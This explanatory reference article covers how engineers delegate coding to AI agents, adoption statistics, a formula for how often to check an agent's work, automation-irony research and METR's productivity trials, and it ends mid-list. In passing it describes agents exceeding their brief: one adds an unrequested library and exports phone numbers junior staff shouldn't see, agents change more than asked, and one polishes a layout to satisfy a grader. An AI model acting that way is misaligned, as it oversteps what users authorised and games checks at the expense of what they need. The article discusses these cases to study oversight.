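# Handing software engineering work to AI agents: measured gains and control over the results

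## What it means to hand engineering work to an AI agent

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to read a software project's files, edit the code and run commands in a loop until it judges the task done. Engineers began handing ordinary work to such agents in early 2025, and as of late 2026 most professional developers use them every week. Some engineers watch the agent and correct it along the way. Others describe the job, do something else, and inspect the finished result, which frees more of their time but gives them fewer chances to steer. Estimates of what engineers gain range from a net slowdown to a several-fold increase in output, partly because researchers measure different things. Understanding those differences requires knowing how software gets from a request to its users.

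### From request to release

Suppose a company makes a web application that helps small shops track their orders, and a customer asks for a button that downloads the order list as a spreadsheet. Someone writes this up as an issue, an entry in the project's shared list of work. The engineers may argue there about exactly what the button should do before one of them takes on the work.

She works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where her changes don't affect anyone else. She records each finished piece (the button, the code that builds the file, a test) as a commit, a set of related changes that she describes briefly and can later undo as a unit. A repository stores the code and its commit history, often on GitHub, where many companies and volunteer projects keep their software.

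When the feature works, she submits a pull request, a bundle of commits that she proposes to add to the main version of the project. A colleague now does the review: he reads the changes, perhaps tries them out, and either asks for modifications or accepts them. If he accepts, he merges the pull request, and the button becomes part of the main code. Customers still don't have it. They get it with the next release, a version of the software that the company issues to users, usually with a version number and a list of what changed. (For a web application the equivalent may be nothing more than putting the new code on the company's servers. A researcher who counts numbered releases will miss some software that people do use.)

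*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, treats software production as a hierarchy that runs from lines of code up through files, commits, pull requests and whole projects to releases. Each level is assembled from the one below it. Moving up a level mostly takes checking, coordination and design decisions rather than typing, so an AI tool can do a great deal at one level and nothing at the next.

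### Three generations of tools

The first widely used AI coding tool was autocomplete. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, and it originally suggested the next few lines as the developer typed, which she could accept or ignore. Chatbots followed within months, and many developers pasted code back and forth between a chat window and their editor. With both tools, the developer had to direct each step of the work herself.

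Agents that work alongside the engineer arrived in early 2025. The engineer describes a task in a sentence or a paragraph, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the project's tests and tries again if they fail. She can watch it work, approve or refuse proposed changes, and interrupt. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, works this way, as does Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic first offered as a command-line tool.

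The third generation works independently. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that developers can assign issues to, as they would to a colleague. According to Demirer and colleagues, the agent starts up on a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the code it needs, edits it, runs tests and adds its commits to a draft pull request. The developer then gets a notification and can merge the work, ask for revisions or reject it. OpenAI offers a similar agent, Codex. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that such independent work takes anywhere from minutes to hours.

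*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) likens autocomplete and chat to pair programming, where two people share one screen, and an agent to a fellow engineer. The tools also enter the hierarchy of engineering work at different levels. In the scheme of Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete helps only with lines of code. An agent working beside the engineer writes lines and whole files, and helps somewhat with commits and pull requests. An agent working alone also produces the commits and the pull request. In their scheme, none of the three assembles a project or decides on a release.

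Engineers can hand work to an AI agent in two modes, which differ in how much the person supervises. In interactive delegation, which some papers call "sync", the engineer gives an agent a task and watches, corrects and redirects it. In unattended delegation, the engineer gives an agent a task and sees only the finished result; the same papers call this "async", and others call it batch or background work. In mid-2025, choosing a tool roughly meant choosing a mode, but that is no longer true. Demirer and colleagues note that Codex and Claude Code can each work either way, with the engineer steering through small steps or assigning a large task and getting back a pull request. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports that a single agent session can now move between GitHub's app, the code editor, the command line and the web, so an engineer could start a job unattended in the morning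 and continue it in her editor after lunch.

### One export button, two ways

Suppose the issue reads, in full, "Add an export button to the orders page." Shop owners can filter the page by date, but the issue doesn't specify whether the file should hold the filtered orders or all of them. Junior staff accounts can't see customers' phone numbers on screen, and nobody has thought about whether those numbers should go into the file.

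In the interactive version, the engineer types the request to an agent in her editor. The agent reads the code for the orders page and proposes exporting the entire order table. She tells it to respect the date filter. A minute into the editing, she notices that it is adding an outside library for writing spreadsheet files, so she interrupts and points it to the one the project already has. The tests pass. She then opens the page herself, logs in as a junior employee, clicks the button and finds phone numbers in the file. She describes the fault and the agent fixes it. She reads the changes and opens a pull request, which a colleague reviews.

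She changed the direction of the work three times, each time at a check-in, when a person looks at unfinished work and can still redirect it. Check-ins take attention, but they let a person catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

In the unattended version, she assigns the same issue to a cloud agent and goes to a meeting. The agent faces the same open questions and settles them without her. It exports the whole table, adds the new library and includes the phone numbers. The tests pass because none of them checks for phone numbers. When she gets back, a draft pull request with a working button is waiting.

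She could shape this work when she wrote the task, and she can again at review, where she can merge the pull request, repair it by hand, close it, or write comments and run the agent again. If she had mentioned the filter and the phone numbers in the issue, the first draft might well have been fine. The result therefore depends a lot on how much she knew to ask for in advance, and on whether the reviewer thinks to log in as a junior employee when the button in front of him plainly works. The benefit is that she was free to attend her meeting, and she could have assigned four more issues on the way there.

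In practice, people often work in a way that falls between these two. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex usage by OpenAI employees and academics, describe people who run several agents at once, monitor them all and step in only when one needs clarification or correction. They still check in, but much less often than they would with a single agent.

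### What a study can measure

Researchers who ask whether agents make engineers more productive may be measuring any of four things, which the export button keeps apart quite well.

| Measure | What the researcher looks at | The export button | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | How much less time a given task takes with AI (the speed gain) | Forty minutes instead of three hours | Whether anyone would have done the task without AI |
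| Code produced | Lines, commits or merged pull requests | Five commits, one merged pull request | Code that nobody needed, or that someone must later repair |
| Software released | New versions or new applications that reach users | The button goes live | Whether anybody clicks it |
| Value | How much more a person's whole output is worth with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they do (the value gain) | Some shops stay with the product because of it | Little in principle, but nobody observes it directly |

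Time per task can mean either the elapsed time or the time the engineer spends working. An unattended agent might take two hours over the button while the engineer spends ten minutes writing the issue and reading the result. Chen and colleagues counted the user's own time. A researcher who measured the time from request to finished code could reach a quite different conclusion about the same task.

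A gain on one measure doesn't guarantee a gain on the next. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work events from 718 firms and found that both AI assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. For agents, they trace the shortfall to code review, where reviews took longer and more work came back for changes. Economists call the share of a gain that carries over from one stage of production to the next its pass-through. Gains in speed can also overstate gains in value. An engineer who builds the export button only because it has become quick to build hasn't saved two hours and twenty minutes, since she would otherwise have skipped it.

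### Levels of use in late 2026

Most detailed figures come from the companies that sell the agents, and the most striking ones concern their own staff. These figures are good evidence of what heavy use looks like but poor evidence about the average engineer. Johnston and colleagues say this of their own data, noting that OpenAI's employees face no limits on how much AI they use.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person sent about four prompts. The agent took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, about half a working week.

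Agents at OpenAI run for longer. Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, Codex worked about 71 hours in an average day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. Nearly 29% of OpenAI's users ran five or more agents at once at some point that week, whereas roughly two-thirds of Codex users outside the company never ran even two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, up from less than one before June.

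Estimates of the share of code that AI writes are hard to compare. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares this with a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, that found 47% of new code to be AI-generated and 90% of developers using coding agents weekly. Google's figure covers one company, Sonar's relies on developers' impressions of their own work, and "significantly assisted" could include a lot of autocomplete. Together, the figures suggest that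 AI writes around half or more of new code, but they don't support a more precise estimate.

Pull requests give a firmer count, because GitHub can observe them. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), found that more than 40% of the pull requests developers opened in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million in the month, about six times the March number (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). If the count grew sixfold while the share grew less than two and a half times, the total number of pull requests must also have more than doubled in half a year. In mid-2025 the practice was still marginal. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) covers 2,361 popular projects that accepted or closed at least some agent-written pull requests between May and July 2025, and the median project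 had one or two in those three months. An agent's draft may come from either mode of delegation, though, and people later reject some drafts and rewrite others.

How much work engineers hand over entirely is the least settled of these questions. The tasks are getting bigger. Johnston and colleagues had an AI model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample of individual Codex users. In December 2025, 2.1% of those users made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more; by May 2026, 25.6% did. These figures reflect each person's largest request in a month, and the typical one may be far smaller. Large tasks can also still need human help. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

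OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most direct figures. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), reports that in October agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't show what share of all research work now runs without people.

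Anthropic uses yet another measure, the share of work that Claude "leads." Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" is the company's own category and doesn't necessarily mean that nobody was watching. Anthropic left non-interactive sessions out of its study of customers' use of Claude Code, though it described them as a substantial share of activity. In June it said it had yet to develop a framework for measuring them.

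## How checking in keeps work on course

An engineer who leaves an agent alone gives up the chance to correct it partway through. Control engineers, who design systems that hold a temperature or speed steady, similarly distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop control. An electric heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for a preset two hours, whatever happens in the room. A heater with a thermostat is closed-loop because a sensor compares the room with the 20 degrees on the dial and switches the heat on or off, so the result of each action affects the next. The timer works well if whoever set it guessed the weather correctly, but the thermostat also works after a bad guess or when a window is open.

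An agent working unattended still gets some feedback, because it corrects itself when a test fails. Glaser, in *The Elastic Loop*, an online book about working with agents, calls this kind of fast automatic correction "backpressure". In one of his examples, a check rejects a commit because a variable name breaks the project's naming rules, and the agent renames the variable and tries again. Such checks hold the agent to a set standard, but nobody is there to say when that standard is wrong for the situation.

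### Errors of execution and errors of aim

Suppose the agent that built the export button had written code that crashes whenever an order has no delivery date. That would be an error of execution, where the goal is right but the code doesn't meet it. A test can catch it, and the agent can often repair it without help. Including the phone numbers in the file was an error of aim, because the code worked as designed but no shop owner would have asked for that design. The tests passed because a test compares the code with something already written down, and nobody had written down that junior staff mustn't get the numbers. Any new test the agent wrote would have followed the same reading of the request and passed too, so only a person who knew what the shop wanted could catch the fault.

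Once the engineer writes a rule about phone numbers and a test to enforce it, the agent can catch its own violations. In the *Why* chapter of The Elastic Loop, Glaser says that a passing score helps only if the criteria reflect what the team needs. If an automatic grader accepts a dashboard for its polished layout even though urgent cases are hard to find, the agent may keep polishing the layout.

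Much of what developers correct seems to be errors of aim. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), which draws on industry reports and toolmakers' surveys, argues that incorrect code is often a smaller obstacle for users than explaining what they want, steering the agent and verifying its output. Neither paper counts errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions and separates failures to carry out an explicit instruction from failures to infer what the developer meant. It includes only misunderstandings that the developer visibly corrected in the conversation, so it omits errors of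 aim that developers missed or fixed by hand without telling the agent.

The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise general-purpose agents on tasks such as planning a trip. The agent sometimes booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants struggled to say whether this was a mistake. Only the traveller can decide that, and she may not have considered the trade-off until she saw the hotel.

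A longer, more careful request prevents some misunderstandings about the goal, but people find it hard to judge how much detail is enough. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer says that they "don't always know in advance" how much hand-holding an agent will need, and developers often second-guess whether they have made their intent clear. A human colleague can infer what a vague request leaves out and adjust along the way, but agents made more brittle decisions when the instructions lacked detail.

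Agents can answer some of their own questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Answers to such questions are sometimes in a project's tests or issue history, so an agent that looks there first may avoid interrupting the person. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so after a few failures the agent should ask.

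Sometimes nobody fully knows the requirements when the work starts. Glaser imagines a team that is redesigning a dashboard for deciding which support cases need attention. An agent builds several variants and the team tries them together. A designer notices that the urgent case is hard to find, and a domain expert explains that the apparent order of priority would send people to the wrong case, so the team changes the requirements. Even a careful request could not have included these points, because the team learned them by using the variants.

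*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into software and revise the ideas as they learn, from a "how loop", in which the software gets built. Engineers can hand the how loop to agents and keep the why loop, but they can revise their ideas only as often as they see what the agents have built.

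### How often to look

Checking an agent's work more often takes more attention but reduces rework. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check can also come too early, when there isn't yet enough to judge, or too late, when the agent may have built several components on an unchecked assumption. The paper is a research agenda and has no measurements of its own. A small formula can illustrate the trade-off. The formula and its round numbers are this reference's own, not findings about real engineers.

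Suppose an engineer looks at the agent's work every T minutes, and each check-in takes C minutes of her time. For every minute the agent runs, she spends C/T minutes looking. The agent takes wrong turns at a rate of r per minute, and it builds on each one until her next look. Wrong turns come at random moments, so on average each one falls halfway between two check-ins and wastes T/2 minutes of agent time. Let w be the number of her own minutes that a wasted agent-minute costs her. It is 1 if she is waiting for the result, and less if she has other work to get on with. Her total cost per agent-minute is

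C/T + w·r·T/2

Longer gaps reduce the cost of looking (C/T) and raise the cost of rework (w·r·T/2). Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best interval, at which the two costs are equal:

T = √(2C/(w·r))

If a check-in takes two minutes, w = 1 and the agent takes one wrong turn every 120 minutes of work, the best interval between check-ins is about 22 minutes. If the agent takes a wrong turn only once every 480 minutes, the best interval is about 44 minutes.

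The formula has the same form as a rule from 1970s computing. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, Young (1974) asked how often a long-running program should save its state so that a crash wouldn't send it back to the beginning. He found that the interval should be the square root of 2 × the time a save takes × the average time between failures. For an IBM machine that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, the interval was 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that researchers and practitioners have used the rule for fifty years. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, while an agent's wrong turn spoils the work done until the next check, but the expected loss in both cases is half an interval.

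Young assumed that failures are noticed immediately. Crashes usually are, but an agent that has misread a request keeps working, and the person who checks may see nothing wrong. If each check-in catches an existing error with probability d, catching it takes 1/d check-ins on average. The first comes an average of half an interval after the error and each later one a full interval after the previous one, so the expected waste grows from T/2 to T(1/d − 1/2). The best interval becomes √(C/(w·r·(1/d − 1/2))).

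| Time between wrong turns | Chance that a look catches the error (d) | Length of a check-in (C) | Best interval (T) | Engineer's cost per hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 100% | 2 minutes | 22 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 480 minutes | 100% | 2 minutes | 44 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 50% | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 480 minutes | 40% | 2 minutes | 22 minutes | 11 minutes |
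| 120 minutes | 100% | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

So engineers should check less often as agents improve, but the best interval grows only with the square root of reliability, so an agent that is four times as reliable should be checked half as often. If the best interval is longer than the task, the engineer should leave the agent alone until review. With the more reliable agent, that applies to any task under about 44 minutes. The interval doesn't have to be exact, because checking twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the total overhead by only 25%.

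An engineer who is worse at spotting an agent's wrong turns should check more often, and she also loses more time. If the agent becomes four times as reliable but her chance of spotting a wrong turn drops from 100% to 40%, she should check every 22 minutes and will lose 11 minutes an hour, the same as before either change.

Errors of aim may also fall more slowly than errors of execution, because the missing information is often something only a person knows. If half the wrong turns in the 120-minute case are errors of aim, eliminating every error of execution lengthens the best interval between check-ins only from 22 minutes to 31. Agents that get better at searching records or asking questions could lengthen it further.

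There is some experimental support for checking partway. Zhou and colleagues built a model of the time a person spends confirming the work, finding the first mistake and waiting for the agent to redo the steps after it. They used it to schedule check-ins for 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. People finished in 229 seconds on average when they checked at the scheduled points, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came midway, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

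The saving probably wouldn't be as large with current coding agents. The researchers planted a mistake in six of every seven trials. They also scheduled the checks for agents that get between 87.5% and 93% of steps right. At that accuracy, only about a third of runs would finish without an error. An agent that completes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, as OpenAI estimated for October 2026, must make far fewer errors per step. The tasks also had a clear right answer, so the experiment mostly provides evidence about execution errors.

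### What the formula leaves out

The formula spaces check-ins evenly, but some mistakes do more damage than others. Zhou and colleagues observe that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals, and suggest that people review a plan before the agent starts. Reichel and colleagues would have the agent pause before decisions that a lot of later work will depend on, such as choosing an outside library. Glaser would review the proposed approach and then the first working version, letting the agent run in between.

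Counting only lost minutes also understates the harm from errors that nobody can undo. If the export file has already gone to a junior employee's home computer, the agent-minutes spent building it are a trivial part of the damage. An engineer might sensibly require the agent to ask before any irreversible step, whatever the check-in interval.

C covers the minutes she spends looking, but a check-in may also break her concentration on other work, and getting back into it takes time. Adding that time to C would lengthen the best interval. With several agents, questions compete for the same person. Wang and colleagues proved that no ranking of questions that looks at each agent separately can always be optimal, because which question she should answer first depends on what else is waiting. They also found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, since the answer may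 arrive while it is busy. In their simulations, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. They assume that the person always answers correctly, so their model has no equivalent of a low d.

When d is low, checking more often may not help. The formula treats every look as a fresh chance to catch the error, but an engineer who has never heard of the rule about phone numbers will miss the problem at the fifth look just as she did at the first. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review can even fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Most importantly, the formula treats d as fixed, while researchers in a much older literature on automation argue that d falls when people stop doing the work themselves.

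### Whether the person stays a good judge

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and aircraft, where designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch the machinery and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge objected that this arrangement deprives people of the practice they need to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge suspected that such plants depended on skills the next generation wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

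She also described a short-term loss unrelated to skill. An operator in control carries a current picture of the process in his head, built up from his recent predictions and decisions. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An engineer who returns to an agent after an hour of other work is in a similar position. If she needed 15 minutes to rebuild her picture of the work before each useful check, the best interval in the 120-minute case would be an hour, and checking and rework together would take her half an hour for every hour the agent ran. She can skip the 15 minutes, but then she catches less.

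Some of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to software. She cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, but an engineer doesn't have to watch an agent continuously. An engineer can also leave a pull request until the next day, while a plant operator may have only seconds to act. Bainbridge remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

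Endsley and Kiris reported an experiment on the same problem in 1995. They had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide without it. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they had gone from working the problem out to passively taking in the system's output.

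In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley concludes from thirty years of such research that the more a system automates, and the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. She calls this the automation conundrum. A review of 37 studies also found very little correlation between how aware people think they are and how aware they actually are. An engineer therefore can't rely on her own sense of how well she understands the project to decide when to check in.

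Most of the proposed remedies have people keep some of the work. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had proposed to keep operators involved. Interactive delegation is roughly one such level. For finished work, Glaser recommends predicting what the software will do when an input changes, then changing the input to see.

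*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when quick judgement deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were good, but they found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot infections before blood tests detected them. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he stayed confident even after the results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound, and that expertise is usually uneven, so someone can be excellent at one part of a job and no better than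 a novice at another.

Engineers can find out within minutes whether code runs, but finding out whether they built the right thing takes much longer. Glaser notes that a team may wait weeks to learn whether people find and handle the urgent cases on its new dashboard, and even then the cause of the result may be unclear. An engineer could easily be an expert at judging whether code is sound, have little skill at judging which features are worth building, and not notice the difference.

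But managers and architects have long judged work they didn't do. An architect can see that a wall is in the wrong place without laying bricks. Kahneman and Klein's evidence gives this some support. They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, none of whom produce what they assess. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are reliable cues and plenty of practice at judging with good feedback, and neither requires making the thing being judged. An engineer who reviews ten agents' work might get more of that practice than one who writes everything herself.

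The analogy is weaker in other respects. Many engineering managers wrote code for years before they managed anyone, so their competence may be the kind that worried Bainbridge, left over from doing the work themselves. It therefore tells us little about people who start out supervising agents. Good employees also help managers judge what the work should achieve, by asking about a strange request or remembering what the customer said last month. Agents do this less reliably, though they could improve.

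Managers aren't uniformly good judges either. Shanteau's list of occupations in which experienced people performed poorly includes personnel selectors and college admissions officers, who often don't find out how the people they turned down would have done. The reply therefore holds best for engineers who learn what became of the work they accepted. An engineer who merges an agent's code and has to explain its failure a month later still gets feedback, but if she passes the bug report straight to another agent, she may never find out what she missed. The older studies can't settle how much delegation affects programmers' skill, but researchers have started to measure it directly.

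## Randomised trials of time saved

An engineer who finishes a job in an hour with an agent can't know how long it would have taken her alone. Researchers can estimate this with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets AI or which tasks they may use it on. The two groups then differ, on average, only in their access to AI, so a difference in completion time too large to be noise is probably due to the AI. This worked reasonably well while the tools only completed lines of code. Agents have made such trials much harder to run, mostly because many engineers now refuse to be in the group without AI.

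### Trials from the autocomplete years

In the first trials, every developer did the same small exercise. In 2023, Peng and colleagues reported that developers with GitHub Copilot wrote a basic web server in 56% less time than developers without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, argue that such an exercise is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on. Google ran a similar trial in 2024 with 96 of its own developers. Those with AI tools took 96 minutes on a set task and the others took 114, according to Thomas (2026), in *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, a German-language review of the evidence by a software team lead. Google's researchers warned that their margin of error was large.

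The largest trial, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), combined experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company ran on 4,867 of their own developers during ordinary work. Each firm gave a random subset access to Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, counted as pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the plausible range is about 6% to 46%. Thomas notes that only Microsoft's result was clearly larger than its uncertainty. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it.

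If the developers worked the same hours on tasks of the same size, completing 26% more tasks means spending about 21% less time on each. But nobody held task size constant. A developer with a new tool might split one pull request into two, which would raise the count without making the work any faster.

Thomas also describes a three-week trial with 106 developers at a large software company. Access to Copilot changed neither the number of pull requests nor the time spent, yet 84% reported positive changes in their daily work. The trial was too short and small to rule out a gain. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, soon found a much larger gap between impressions and measurements.

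### METR's early-2025 trial

METR wanted to use real tasks and a measure that AI couldn't inflate. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had, on average, worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

Each developer listed real issues from the project, breaking up any likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet; otherwise, they could not use any generative AI. They worked as usual, in most cases recording their screens, then submitted a pull request and made the changes the reviewer asked for. They reported the time they had spent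 before and after review. Because developers listed the issues before the coin flip, they could not make AI look faster by splitting the work into smaller issues when AI was allowed.

The result is a percentage change in completion time. A change of +19% turns an hour's task into 71 minutes, and −18% turns it into 49. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin flips had happened to give the AI group slightly harder issues, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in essence is

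log(time) = a + b·log(forecast time without AI) + c·(1 if AI allowed, 0 if not)

The effect of AI is then eᶜ − 1, the proportional change in time between two issues that the developer expected to be equally hard.

The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without, and those with AI allowed took 19% longer (confidence interval +2% to +39%). Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were better at judging which issues would take longer, as their forecasts for each issue correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

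Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle slightly more.

Becker and colleagues went through 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it where it didn't help.
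- They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the issues they knew best.
- The projects were big and old, averaging over 1.1 million lines of code, and developers reported that AI did worse in such surroundings.
- The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.
- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have, the kind whose absence leads to errors of aim.

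The evidence was mixed, unclear or missing for nine more explanations of the slowdown. Some developers said being in an experiment led them to overuse AI, but those who reported normal use slowed down about as much. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why they kept using a tool that slowed them down. Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, so some of the extra time may have gone into extra code. Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations, including cheating (3 cases in 54 recordings) and outdated models.

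Of the five supported explanations, the tools' unreliability has changed most. Early tests by Becker and colleagues suggested that in 2025 an unattended agent could often write the core code for an issue from these projects, but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the project required. OpenAI's success rates for October 2026 suggest that agents now finish much more. Experts still know their own projects well, which makes them hard to outperform.

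Sixteen developers is also a small number. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates that the results of repeat trials could range from 55% less time to 193% more if the effect of AI varies between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics. It puts the probability of an average slowdown at 66% to 79%, which is evidence of a slowdown but far from proof.

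Task selection is another reason for caution about METR's first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Large open-ended projects also stayed out because they were hard to package as an issue, though AI might have helped more with them. The same problem undermined METR's next trial.

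### The follow-up, and the people who wouldn't go without

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved on to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers across 143 repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the estimates in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but said they didn't trust them.

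| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | An hour's task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Taken at face value, AI went from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up within a year. Better tools, practice, or the absence of the six people who didn't come back could explain the change. The new developers' estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers'. This is a little surprising, because if big, familiar projects caused the original slowdown, people working on smaller and newer ones should have gained more. But the two groups' intervals overlap almost completely, so the difference may be noise.

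Both of the later intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns about posts that presented the −18% estimate as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That estimate is for ten people and comes from an experiment that its designers abandoned.

METR abandoned it mainly because of selection effects, biases that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More and more developers told METR that they wouldn't do half of their work without AI, even when they could choose the tasks and were paid for them. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the research but didn't want to give up AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR doesn't report what share of tasks they withheld. One avoided submitting issues that AI could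 finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Lower pay probably made this worse. METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with tedious work without AI. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the bigger cause, but pay and the tools changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

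Refusals and withheld tasks push the estimate in the same direction. If the enthusiasts stay away and everyone else holds back the tasks where they expect AI to help most, the trial is left with people and tasks for which AI makes less difference, and it understates the time saved. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound. It also reported several smaller problems, without saying which way each one pushes:

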